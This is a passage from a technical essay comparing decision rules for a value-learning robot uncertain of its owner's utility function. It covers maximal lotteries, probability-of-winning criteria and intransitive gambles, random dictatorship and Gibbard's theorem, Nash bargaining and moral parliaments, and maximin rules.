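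The proof encloses the curve $\sigma$ between straight lines. Let $L=1/4$, the slope of $\sigma$ at zero, and let $\ell=(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$, which is $1/\eta$ times the height the curve gains between 0 and $\eta$. Since $\sigma$ flattens out, $\ell$ is smaller than $L$. For any utilities between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u(x)-u(y))\big)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \eta\big(L\,u(x)-\ell\,u(y)\big).$$

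If $x$ is better, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, and replacing $L$ by the smaller $\ell$ in front of $u(y)$ only raises the right-hand side. If $y$ is better, the curve lies below the chord, and replacing $\ell$ by $L$ in front of $u(x)$ raises it too. The right-hand side is linear, so one can average it over all candidates and over any lottery. Now let $\lambda$ be a maximal lottery and $a^*$ the option with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half of its contests against $a^*$, and therefore

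$$0\ \le\ \eta\big(L\,W(\lambda)-\ell\,W(a^*)\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{W(a^*)}{W(\lambda)}\ \le\ \frac L\ell.$$

Substituting the values of $L$ and $\ell$ gives the formula.

If each person contributes a single comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a loss smaller than a factor of $L/\ell$. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority has utility 1 for one special option and 0 for everything else, while the majority has a small positive utility for every option except the special one. They balance the two groups so that every comparison comes out at exactly 50%. The special option has $L/\ell$ times the average utility of any other, but the comparisons don't reveal which option it is, so a rule can only guess. With $\eta=5$, for example, a fifth of the people might prefer $x$ by a full unit and the rest prefer $y$ by 0.1. The votes are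 then almost exactly even, as they would be if everyone were indifferent, though $x$ has about two and a half times the average utility of $y$.

Suppose the fruit shop has $m$ kinds of fruit, Ann likes one of them, and each bundle is just small enough for the basket to keep its majority against it. As $m$ grows, the ratio of a bundle's average utility to the basket's approaches the same limit, $L/\ell$. The bound therefore cannot be tightened, even if unusual populations are excluded.

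As the noise vanishes, $\eta$ goes to infinity and so does the bound. The curve $\sigma$ becomes a step, and a person who prefers one option by 0.1 chooses it as reliably as a person who prefers it by a full unit. The frequencies then contain only the rankings, and the loss is again unlimited.

These results concern comparisons pooled from many people. For one principal with stable tastes, the noise is more useful than the bound suggests. Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated comparisons by the same person would reveal that person's utilities up to an added constant, so nothing need be lost. If Ann's choices really follow the Bradley–Terry model, Bob should use them to estimate how much she likes each fruit instead of treating her choices as votes.

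A robot that has full utility functions on a common scale could also add the noise itself, by computing its margins from $\sigma$ instead of from rankings. For small $\eta$ the curve is nearly straight, so each margin is close to $\eta/2$ times the difference in average utility, and a maximal lottery nearly maximises expected utility. For large $\eta$ the robot is in effect using ordinary maximal lotteries. The parameter therefore sets how much the robot relies on the common scale, though it relies on it to some degree at any finite $\eta$.

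Mistakes indicate strength of preference only if they become rarer as the stakes rise. If Ann is in a hurry and reaches for the wrong shelf one time in ten, regardless of what the shelves hold, her mistakes don't show how much she cares. Halpern and colleagues mention the time a person takes to decide as another possible signal.

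## Choosing by the probability of doing better

Suppose Bob has learned exactly what Ann wants. One utility function now has probability 1, so he no longer has to compare units or count votes among candidates. He still does not maximise her utility if outcomes depend on chance. His aim in the game is to finish ahead of Carl by Ann's utility function, and it makes no difference how far ahead. If $X$ and $Y$ are the utilities that two policies happen to produce, the margin of the first policy over the second is

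$$\Pr(X>Y)-\Pr(Y>X).$$

*Maximal lotteries for value learning* gives two examples in which Ann's utility equals her wealth. In the first, Bob can get her $10 for certain or a 10% chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $100 on average, but Bob takes the $10 because it does better 90% of the time. Caution can't explain his choice in the second example, where he turns down a certain $100 for a 60% chance of $101. That choice loses Ann $39.40 on average and gains her at most one dollar.

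Both choices follow from one rule. Let one gamble pay a larger sum with probability $x$ and another pay a smaller sum with independent probability $y$, with nothing otherwise. The first gamble does better whenever it pays. The second does better only when it pays and the first doesn't, which has probability $(1-x)y$. Bob therefore takes the first gamble when

$$x>(1-x)\,y\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x(1+y)>y\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x>\frac{y}{1+y}.$$

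The threshold does not depend on the two sums of money. Against a certain payment ($y=1$), Bob chooses the larger prize only if its chance is above one half, whether it is larger by a dollar or by a million. When $y$ is small, the threshold is only just below $y$, so Bob would take a 1% chance of $1 over a 0.9% chance of a million.

The criterion agrees with expected utility when there are only two levels of utility, as when a parcel either arrives or doesn't, but the two can disagree when there are three or more. With two levels, doing better than Carl means succeeding where he fails, and the policy that is more likely to succeed also has the higher expected utility.

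### Repeating the gamble

The post notes that if Bob faces the same gamble many times in an episode, the winning policy approaches maximising expected utility. Seven times is enough to reverse the first example. Always taking the $10 gives Ann $70, and always gambling gives her more than that if at least one gamble pays, which happens with probability

$$1-0.9^7\approx 52\%.$$

The figure is 47% with six repetitions and reaches 99% with 44. The $101 gamble loses its advantage after only two rounds, because it then comes out ahead only if it pays both times, which has a 36% chance.

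The reason is the law of large numbers. Let $d$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the difference in utility per round between two policies. After $n$ independent rounds, the policy with the higher expected utility leads by $nd$ on average, with a standard deviation of $s\sqrt n$. Its probability of being ahead is therefore roughly $\Phi(d\sqrt n/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and this approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The argument holds only if utilities add up over rounds and Bob and Carl settle the contest once, at the end. If they settled it after every round, Bob would take the $10 every time.

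The rule doesn't converge smoothly to expected utility either. Over seven rounds Bob can also combine the two options, for example by gambling six times and taking $10 once. This beats seven gambles two times in three, because the extra $10 puts it ahead whenever both policies have had the same number of successful gambles. But it loses 53% of the time to seven safe payments, which in turn lose to seven gambles, so each of the three policies loses to one of the others.

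Repetition can even reverse a comparison when it has no difference in expected utility to work on. Futility Closet's *Schwenk Dice* (2018) describes three dice that Allen Schwenk discovered in 2000:

| Die | Faces | Average | One roll each | Two rolls each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2, 2, 2, 11, 11, 14 | 7 | Beats green, 58.3% | Beats blue, 52.1% |
| Blue | 0, 3, 3, 12, 12, 12 | 7 | Beats red, 58.3% | Beats green, 53.5% |
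| Green | 1, 1, 1, 13, 13, 13 | 7 | Beats blue, 58.3% | Beats red, 53.5% |

With one roll, blue beats red. With two rolls, red beats blue, and the other two comparisons change direction as well.

### Gambles that beat each other in a circle

A simpler set of three gambles shows what a circle means for Bob. Each pays one of three amounts, in dollars, with equal probability:

- Gamble A pays 2, 4 or 9.
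- Gamble B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- Gamble C pays 3, 5 or 7.

A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, because the 2 and the 4 each beat the 1, and the 9 beats all three of B's values. B beats C in five, because the 6 beats the 3 and the 5, and the 8 beats all three of C's values. C also beats A in five, because the 3 beats the 2, and the 5 and the 7 each beat the 2 and the 4.

Each margin is 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9, so the only maximal lottery over the three gambles gives each of them probability 1/3. Bob randomises although he has no doubt about Ann's utility function. He can do so even when the gambles' average payoffs differ. All three average $5 here, but changing the 9 to 900 raises gamble A's average to $302 without changing any of the comparisons, so Bob still picks A only one time in three.

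The post's rule can produce a circle by itself. Brandl and Brandt give an example with four abstract outcomes, to which one can attach sums of money:

- A certain $100 beats a 40% chance of $300, because the gamble fails 60% of the time.
- A 40% chance of $300 beats a 60% chance of $200, because the threshold is 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%.
- A 60% chance of $200 beats a certain $100, because the threshold is 50%.

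This is called the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. It can occur only with at least four possible outcomes, here $0, $100, $200 and $300.

### When the gambles are correlated

So far Bob's luck and Carl's have been independent. The post's formula assumes this, but its story doesn't settle the matter. Carl lives in a world exactly like Bob's, and perhaps a die that shows 4 for Bob also shows 4 for Carl. Suppose the robots choose between two gambles on a single die:

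| Die shows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble pays | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Second gamble pays | $1.50 | $2.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 | $5.50 | $0.50 |

If the same roll decides both gambles, the second does better five times in six. If each robot has its own roll, the first does better in 21 of the 36 combinations, or 58%, even though each gamble's own odds are the same as before. A reversal like this is sometimes called Blyth's paradox, after Colin Blyth, who published in 1972 a collection of paradoxes about choosing among random alternatives.

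The first gamble is better for Ann. It pays 50 cents more on average, and for any amount, it is at least as likely to pay that much, and for some amounts it is more likely. Decision theorists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Bob's criterion always respects dominance when the draws are independent, which is a good reason to give Carl his own dice. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, studies the same criterion as a theory of human choice. An earlier version of the paper reviews experiments in which people often chose a dominated gamble when it seemed better state by state.

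Correlation also changes the threshold for the two prizes. Suppose the smaller prize has a 50% chance of paying. The threshold for the larger one is then 33% if the draws are independent, 25% if it pays only when the smaller one does, and 50% if the two never pay together.

### A utility function for pairs of outcomes

Ordinary utility functions give a number to each outcome. Peter Fishburn, who also proposed maximal lotteries, introduced a more general theory in 1982 that gives a number $\phi(a,b)$ to each pair, for how much better it is to get $a$ than $b$. One then prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ when

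$$\phi(p,q)=\sum_{a,b}p_a\,q_b\,\phi(a,b)>0,\qquad \phi(b,a)=-\phi(a,b).$$

The second condition makes $\phi$ skew-symmetric, and the double sum is linear in each lottery, so the theory is called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) note in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* that it reduces to expected utility when $\phi(a,b)=u(a)-u(b)$. Bob's criterion sets $\phi(a,b)$ to 1 when $a$ is better than $b$, −1 when it is worse and 0 when they tie.

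A dice game from Saari (1986), in *The Source of Some Paradoxes from Social Choice and Probability*, helps to compare the possibilities. Two players each roll their own weighted die, and the loser pays the winner the difference between the faces, raised to the power $k$. For $a>b$ this means $\phi(a,b)=(a-b)^k$:

| Power | What the loser pays for a difference of 1 | And for a difference of 5 | Theory |
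|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | 1 | 1 | Probability of doing better |
| $k=1$ | 1 | 5 | Expected utility |
| $k=2$ | 1 | 25 | A form of regret theory |

Suppose we choose which die has the higher expected payoff for each power from 1 to 4, and also which die is more likely to win a roll. Saari shows that some weighting of the dice satisfies all five choices at once. In general, therefore, Bob learns nothing about which policy has the higher expected utility from knowing which is more likely to do better.

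Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, describes people who mind one large disappointment more than several small ones that add up to it. Bob's criterion errs in the opposite direction by ignoring the size of a disappointment. Brandt and colleagues interpret it as choosing the lottery less likely to cause regret afterwards, which is accurate if all regrets count the same. The noisy margins computed from the curve $\sigma$ lie between the first two rows of the table, because they grow with the difference in utility but level off.

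Economists call the criterion a pairwise-comparison preference, and Brandl and Brandt's Arrow-style theorem requires individuals to have preferences of this kind. Blavatskyy calls it a preference for the most probable winner and presents it as a rule of thumb that people use when gambles have equal or similar expected values. It does little harm in those cases, but Bob applies it to every choice.

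### Which axioms fail

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from four conditions. Completeness requires that every pair of lotteries can be compared, and continuity requires that a strict preference remain after tiny changes in the probabilities. Bob's criterion meets both but violates the third condition, transitivity, as the circles show. The fourth, independence, says that if $p$ is better than $q$, then a coin toss between $p$ and some third lottery is better than a coin toss between $q$ and that third lottery.

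The post's second example is enough to break it. Bob prefers a 60% chance of $101 to a certain $100. If a coin toss then cancels the deal half the time, leaving Ann with nothing whichever option he picks, he has to choose between a 30% chance of $101 and a 50% chance of $100. He would need a chance above 0.5/1.5, or 33%, to prefer the $101, so he switches to the $100. If the same toss cancelled both Bob's deal and Carl's, he wouldn't switch, because a cancelled deal would be a tie and everything else would be as before. With separate tosses, Bob can win with the smaller prize just because Carl's deal was cancelled.

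Blavatskyy characterises the criterion by replacing independence with weaker conditions and adding one called fanning-in, which describes how the attitude to risk changes with the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes. An agent using the criterion is extremely cautious when the worst outcome is nearly certain. For example, it chooses a 1% chance of $1 over a 0.9% chance of $1 million. It is extremely willing to take risks when the best outcome is nearly certain.

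Researchers dispute how far people behave like this. The best-known violations of independence, starting with Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox, mostly go in the opposite direction, although Blavatskyy also cites experiments that found fanning-in. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox to test whether people's choices would form cycles, and Brandl and Brandt count the results as significant evidence for pairwise comparison. Even if people do choose this way, Ann may not want her robot to.

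### The money pump

The classic objection to circular preferences is that a trader can repeatedly take money from anyone who has them. Suppose Bob holds gamble C from the first circle. A trader offers to replace it with B for one cent. B beats C, and a cent is too small to change any comparison between prizes that differ by at least a dollar, so Bob pays. For another cent he swaps B for A, and for a third he swaps A for C. He now holds C again but has spent three cents of Ann's money, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

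Brandl and Brandt answer that the trader succeeds only by never showing Bob the whole menu. If Bob could choose from all lotteries over A, B and C, he would take the equal draw. Its margin against each of the three gambles is zero, so no swap is a strict improvement and he has no reason to pay for one. A theorem that Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 guarantees that continuous and convex preferences always have such a best lottery, even when they are cyclic, provided the menu includes all mixtures of its members, is bounded and includes its limits. For skew-symmetric bilinear utility, the minimax theorem gives the same result.

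This reply protects Bob only until he makes the draw. If the draw gives him B and he then treats "keep B or pay a cent for A" as a new decision with two options, he pays the cent and can be money-pumped from there. To avoid this, he has to choose a complete policy at the start, including his answers to any offers, and stick to it. A policy of trading all the way round the circle ends with the original gamble minus three cents, so stochastic dominance rules it out. The robot as defined chooses complete policies, but a robot that solves the game afresh whenever someone makes an offer can be money-pumped.

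Fishburn objected, more radically, that the argument uses money, which people rank transitively, to judge preferences that are not transitive. That may be a fair defence of someone whose preferences really are circular. But Ann has an ordinary utility function and ranks the gambles transitively. She pays the three cents only because Bob's rule is circular.

### Is winning the final goal?

The post's own defence is that independence has to hold only for final goals. It accepts that Bob violates independence with respect to Ann's utility, but says that earning her utility is only a means to him, and that the outcomes he cares about are winning and losing the game.

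As a claim about consistency, this is correct. Fix the lottery $q$ that Carl uses, and count a tie as half a win. Bob's chance of winning with a lottery $p$ is then

$$\sum_a p_a\,w_q(a),\qquad w_q(a)=\Pr(\text{Carl gets less than }a)+\tfrac12\Pr(\text{Carl gets exactly }a).$$

This is an ordinary expected utility with $w_q$ as the utility function, so Bob satisfies independence and transitivity as long as the rival is fixed. For example, if Carl takes the 10% chance of $1,000, $w_q$ is 0.45 for nothing, 0.90 for $10 and 0.95 for $1,000. Ten dollars is worth nearly as much to Bob as a thousand because Carl usually gets nothing. The circles and reversals appear because changing the rival changes $w_q$.

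But showing that the robot is consistent does not answer Ann's main complaint. A fund manager who earns a bonus for beating a competitor can be consistent and still take bad risks with a client's savings. Ann's robot was supposed to treat the game as a means to her utility, but the defence makes her utility a means to winning the game. It also removes the reason for having Carl, which was to let Bob compare policies without a common unit for different candidate utility functions. With a single utility function there is only one unit, so the contest solves no problem and can reduce Ann's utility by any amount.

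The obvious fix is to have the robots compare their policies' expected utilities instead of the actual outcomes. Then, when the utility function is known, the policy with the highest expected utility beats every policy with a lower one, so Bob maximises expected utility. The post discusses this change but raises a doubt about it, because it is unclear whether the expectations should be based on Bob's beliefs or Ann's.

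## Drawing one candidate utility function at random

Random dictatorship needs no imaginary rival. Bob draws one candidate utility function from the prior and follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to it. If he already knows what Ann wants, every draw gives the same function, and he takes the 10% chance of $1,000 that he turned down when he was trying to beat Carl. Otherwise, an option's probability is the combined probability of the candidates that rank it first:

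$$f(a)=\sum_{i:\ u_i\text{ ranks }a\text{ first}}p_i.$$

Like the contest with Carl, this rule needs no common scale.

In the fruit shop, the rule is the equal draw, which picks each of the three fruits with probability 1/3. Bob never buys the basket, because no candidate ranks it first. In the three-option cycle he picks $x$ with probability 0.40, $y$ with 0.25 and $z$ with 0.35, whereas the maximal lottery gave them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Random dictatorship depends only on which option each candidate ranks first. If the candidate with probability 0.40 instead ranked $x$ over $z$ over $y$, $z$ would be the Condorcet winner and a maximal lottery would pick it for certain, but random dictatorship would still pick it with probability only 0.35.

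The rule satisfies Garrabrant's version of participation, which maximal lotteries fail. If Bob shifts weight $w$ to Ann's true utility function $u_i$, her expected utility becomes

$$(1-w)\,U_i(f)+w\max_\pi U_i(\pi)\ \ge\ U_i(f),$$

so becoming more confident of the truth in this way never makes her worse off in expectation.

### Gibbard's theorem

Random dictatorship is best known for a theorem about honest voting. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn voters' strict rankings into a lottery over the options. Such a rule is strategyproof if a voter can never raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utility function they have that fits their true ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of unilateral rules, in which only one voter can affect the outcome, and duple rules,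 in which only two fixed options can win. When there are at least three options, a strategyproof rule that is also *ex post* efficient must be a random dictatorship, which draws each voter with a fixed probability.

If the mixture contains a duple rule for $a$ and $b$, that rule picks one of them even when every voter prefers some third option $c$ to both, which is inefficient. The mixture can therefore contain only unilateral rules. When all voters submit the same ranking, efficiency requires choosing their top option. A unilateral rule responds to only one voter, so it must pick that voter's favourite whatever the others submit. The argument fails with just two options, where majority voting is also strategyproof and efficient.

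Strict rankings matter too, because the drawn voter may have two favourites. A common way to break the tie is to draw a second voter. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of handling ties preserves both strategyproofness and efficiency, where efficiency now means that no other lottery is better for everyone.

The theorem also excludes every Condorcet-consistent rule. Brandt, Lederer and Romen therefore weaken the requirements in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. They require only that a rule pick a Condorcet winner with at least a given probability, and pick an option that everyone likes less than another with at most a given probability.

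None of this gives Bob much reason to use the rule for Ann alone, since hypotheses can't misreport. But suppose Ann shares Bob with her flatmate Dora, and each tells him how much she likes each fruit. Ann's true utilities are 10 for apples and 8 for bananas, and Dora's are 4 and 10. If Bob adds up honest reports, bananas win by 18 to 14. If Ann claims that bananas are worth nothing to her, apples win by 14 to 10, and she gets 10 instead of 8. Under random dictatorship the lie gains her nothing, because her report matters only when Bob draws her, and he then buys her favourite anyway. This protection lowers the total utility, since an even draw gives the two of them 16 on average and bananas would give them 18.

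### Fifty-one to forty-nine

Garrabrant suggests a quick test for choosing between random dictatorship and maximal lotteries, in which there are only two options and 51% of voters prefer $c$ to $d$. Someone who thinks $c$ should win for certain should perhaps use maximal lotteries, and someone who thinks it should win with probability 51% should perhaps use random dictatorship. Garrabrant also compares voting to a war it replaces. The majority should always win the vote if the side with more resources would always win the war, but a proportional draw makes more sense if each side's chance of victory would match its share of the resources.

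With one principal and equal stakes, always acting on the most probable utility function pleases the principal more often than drawing one at random. If Ann prefers apples with probability $p > 1/2$ and bananas otherwise, always buying apples pleases her with probability $p$, while drawing a candidate pleases her with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The difference is small when $p$ is 51% (51% against 50.02%) and largest when $p$ is 75% (75% against 62.5%).

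In a town, a daily draw would give the outvoted 49% what they want on about half of the days. One might say something similar for Ann, since a robot that always buys apples could spend a year buying a fruit she dislikes. But if she would mind a whole bad year more than its separate days suggest, a utility function over whole years should already say so. Maximising expected utility could then favour variety without a lottery. (A robot that distrusts its prior may have another reason to mix, which is to hedge against the worst case.)

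Bob could also compromise by drawing several candidates and computing a maximal lottery for that sample alone. With one draw this is random dictatorship, and with very many it is close to the maximal lottery for the full prior. With nine draws and two options, an option with 75% support wins 95% of the time, and one with 51% support wins 52.5% of the time.

### Obeying a terrible guess

The main danger of random dictatorship is that Bob will sometimes act on a candidate that is almost certainly wrong. Suppose kiwi is Ann's favourite fruit according to one candidate, which has probability 0.1%, but would put her in hospital according to all the others. Bob then buys kiwis with probability 0.1%. If he draws a new candidate every day, he has a 31% chance of buying them at least once in a year. Drawing a single candidate for the whole year keeps the chance at 0.1%, which is a good reason to apply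 the rule to complete policies rather than to separate purchases. A maximal lottery never includes kiwis here, because an option that loses to every other option would have a negative margin against the lottery.

The same feature does limit how much damage a strange candidate can do. Armstrong's theory about population size would dominate an average because its numbers are so large, but here it determines the choice only when Bob draws it.

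Philosophers disagree about whether even a small chance of obeying such a view is acceptable. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) discusses someone who could save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man called George in front of it, and who has 10% credence in a theory that says to push and 90% in one that forbids it. If this person picks a theory by a draw weighted by credence, there is a one in ten chance that George is pushed. One of the three authors finds randomising intuitively plausible in this case, and another finds it wildly unattractive. For a robot acting for one person, the draw seems reckless, because it could kill George and fairness to a theory with 10% credence is no reason to risk that.

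### Compromises that a draw misses

Random dictatorship can also be worse than another option under every candidate utility function. This happens when one option is a basket with nine of each fruit. Bob never buys that basket, because no candidate ranks it first.

Kaczmarek and colleagues have a less artificial example. Ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. The agent is equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much:

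| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Draw one view and follow it | 15 | 7.5 |

Both views prefer blocking neither shaft to the draw, but a pure draw never selects it.

### Nash bargaining

One repair is to let the candidates bargain. Each has power in proportion to its probability, and they look for a lottery that all of them like better than failing to agree. John Nash's solution, adapted to unequal probabilities, chooses the lottery that maximises

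$$\prod_i\big(U_i(\lambda)-d_i\big)^{p_i},$$

where $d_i$ is candidate $i$'s utility if the bargaining fails. Together these values form the disagreement point. Subtracting $d_i$ removes the problem with the geometric mean that lorxus proposed, whose recommendation changed when a constant was added to one utility function. The constant now cancels, and so does any change of unit.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies this formula to moral theories, using several disagreement points, including each theory's worst available outcome and the result of random dictatorship. If the worst outcomes are the disagreement point, and there are only two options and two theories that prefer different ones, the solution is exactly random dictatorship. To see why, let $q$ be the probability of the option that the first theory prefers. The product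 is proportional to $q^{p_1}(1-q)^{p_2}$, which is largest at $q=p_1$.

A third option can change this. Suppose three options are worth $(1,0)$, $(0.7,0.7)$ and $(0,1)$ under two theories. The solution picks the second option with certainty when the first theory's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. When that probability is 0.9, it picks the first option with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The expected value is then 0.9 under the first theory, the same as with random dictatorship, and 0.23 under the second, instead of 0.1.

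Proportional influence survives in general. Measure utilities from each candidate's worst outcome, and let $\lambda^*$ be the solution. A small step from $\lambda^*$ towards another lottery $\mu$ can't increase the logarithm of the product, so

$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{U_i(\mu)}{U_i(\lambda^*)}\ \le\ 1.$$

No term is negative, so each is at most 1. Setting $\mu$ to the option that maximises $U_i$ gives $U_i(\lambda^*)\ge p_i\max_\pi U_i(\pi)$. If a candidate has probability 0.35, $\lambda^*$ therefore achieves at least 35% of the distance from that candidate's worst outcome to its best. In the fruit shop, Bob draws a fruit when the basket holds up to three of each and buys the basket when it holds four or more, so he avoids the mistake that maximal lottery-lotteries make with four.

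Someone unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more may want to split a donation between them. If value is proportional to the money spent, Nash bargaining recommends a split, but it ranks tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to one cause equally high. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that people who want to split would probably not accept the coin toss.

The disagreement point can also give an unlikely candidate too much influence. Suppose the apple candidate has probability 99% and the banana candidate 1%, and each assigns utility 10 to its own fruit and 0 to the other. If the disagreement point gives the apple candidate less than −990 and the banana candidate zero, the bargaining solution is to buy bananas for certain, because the apple candidate would lose far more without an agreement.

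Their other main objection is that the answer depends on how one divides up decisions. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to work on reducing the risk of extinction. One of two equally likely theories assigns low stakes to the first choice and high stakes to the second. The other theory has the opposite preferences and reverses the stakes. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each. If they bargain over both together, each theory's preference decides the choice to which it assigns higher stakes, so Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right options are the plans an agent can decide on at the time. This helps a robot that chooses complete policies, at least until there are too many policies to compare.

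Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging in 2019, but in the published version (2024) they found it neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

### The Nash Lottery and MaxParC

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) applies the same mathematics to elections. In its Nash Lottery, every voter rates the options, and the rule picks the lottery that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the voters' expected ratings. Heitzig and Simmons prove that only the logarithm distributes power proportionally. The method's drawbacks are that voters can't easily check the calculation, raising one option's rating can increase another option's probability, and the rule often randomises more than it needs to.

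Their second method, MaxParC ("Maximal Partial Consensus"), treats ratings as conditional promises. A voter who rates an option at 30 promises to approve it if less than 30% of voters do not approve it. The rule works out which promises take effect and then draws one ballot. It picks the option with the most approval overall among those approved on that ballot.

Suppose Ann likes apples with probability 0.40, bananas with 0.35 and oranges with 0.25, and the shop also sells a bag of eight apples and eight bananas. Each candidate rates its favourite at 100. The apple and banana candidates rate the bag at 30, and the orange candidate rates it at 0. Only the orange candidate, which has probability 25%, does not approve of the bag. Because 25% is less than 30%, the other two approve of it. Bob buys the bag with probability 0.75 and oranges with 0.25, and the Nash Lottery gives the same result.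 If Ann likes apples, she can expect 6 pieces of fruit she likes, compared with 4 under random dictatorship. If the apple and banana candidates had rated the bag at 20, neither would have approved of it, and Bob would have drawn one of the three kinds of fruit.

Heitzig and Simmons compared the methods in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, with voters who ranged from lazy to strategic. They measured satisfaction on a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for the favourite. Average satisfaction was about 67% under four common majoritarian methods, 61% under the Nash Lottery, MaxParC and a simple Condorcet method, and 57% under random dictatorship. Measured by entropy, MaxParC produced about 60% as much randomness as random dictatorship, and the Nash Lottery about 80%. Heitzig and Simmons consider the loss of satisfaction small compared with the inequality that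 majority rule creates. Range voting selects the option with the highest total score. In over three quarters of cases, the utility gap between the average and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the average utility lost by switching to MaxParC.

That trade is attractive for a town, where the voters are different people. In Ann's case, the voters are only guesses about her utility function, and the average is roughly her expected utility after min-max normalisation. Bob would give up six percentage points for fairness between those guesses. He would also have to invent the conditional ratings, which have little purpose here because they protect voters from one another's strategies and Bob fills in every ballot.

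### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord add bargaining to the draw less formally. In their moral parliament, delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises before the proportional chances vote. They distinguish this from random dictatorship because the ballot drawn may be for a compromise rather than the delegate's own favourite.

They argue that proportional chances prevent a majority from simply overruling everyone else and give all delegates an incentive to bargain, because even a small group's votes change the odds.

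Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare and favours pork pie, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates and favours linguine with clams, 10% in one that counts all animals and favours lentil curry, and 20% in one that forbids only pork. She would choose pork pie if she followed the most probable theory, and linguine if she chose the option most likely to be permissible. They expect the parliament to settle on curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

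To avoid obeying a terrible guess, they suggest that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. The delegates are imaginary, so they can be assumed not to notice that there is no lottery. In a similar version of their own theory, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each moral theory a lottery ticket, and the agent takes whichever option is most likely to win after the bargaining. Both versions keep George safe, but they preserve proportional influence only where a compromise is possible. If the robot can buy only apples or bananas and the split is 51 to 49 for apples, there is nothing to trade, and it buys apples every time.

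Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament's choices can form a cycle, and that handling decisions one at a time can produce a sequence that is worse than another according to every theory. Considering all decisions together would avoid this, but would be far too complex to be practical.

### A planner who chooses at random

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) give an argument for randomising in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*. They suppose that each person's choices are partly random and ask how a planner should combine them. They require the planner to respect any agreement about probabilities. For example, if everyone is at least twice as likely to choose $x$ as $y$, the planner must be too. They prove that a planner meets this condition exactly when its choice probabilities come from a fixed weighted average of the individuals' random utilities,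 which amounts to random dictatorship. However, the theorem allows all the weight to be on one person, and the planner has to randomise only because the individuals do.

They also appeal to fairness. If two people want opposite policies, a coin toss gives each a chance, but the sum of utilities can be the same whether the policy is chosen by coin toss or always favours one of them. They recommend randomising in Condorcet cycles for the same reason. Neither consideration matters much for Ann.

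Their point about unknown strength of preference is more relevant to her. Suppose a common scale exists but Bob doesn't know it. Random dictatorship gives each candidate at least a share $p_i$ of its best utility, measured from its worst outcome. The average is therefore at least $\min_i p_i$ times the best achievable, whatever the true scale. In the fruit shop that is one third. If Bob instead assumes the units are equal and buys apples, but a unit of the banana function is really worth 1,000 of the others, he gets a thousandth of what was possible. The guarantee depends on the probability of the least probable candidate, though, so with the 0.1% kiwi candidate in the prior it also falls to a thousandth.

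## Rules that guard against the worst case

Random dictatorship still relies on a prior. A robot with little confidence in its prior can leave it out and judge every lottery by the candidate utility function that fares worst. Maximin makes the lowest expected utility as high as possible:

$$\max_\lambda\ \min_i\ U_i(\lambda),\qquad U_i(\lambda)=\sum_\pi\lambda(\pi)\,U_i(\pi).$$

Minimax regret looks instead at what each candidate loses compared with the policy that is best for it, and makes the largest loss as small as possible:

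$$\min_\lambda\ \max_i\ \Big(\max_\pi U_i(\pi)-U_i(\lambda)\Big).$$

In the fruit shop the two rules agree:

| Purchase | Lowest expected utility | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of one fruit | 0 | 10 |
| Basket | 1 | 9 |
| One of the three fruits, drawn at random | 10/3 | 20/3 |

Both rules choose the basket if Bob has to pick one purchase for certain, and the equal draw if he may randomise. No other lottery does as well. If a lottery gives the basket probability $s$, its expected utilities under the three candidates sum to $10(1-s)+3s=10-7s$. The lowest of the three is therefore at most 10/3, and it reaches 10/3 only if $s=0$ and the fruits are equally likely.

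### An opponent who chooses Ann's tastes

Bob can find a maximin lottery with a linear program that has one unknown for each policy and one constraint for each candidate:

$$\begin{aligned}
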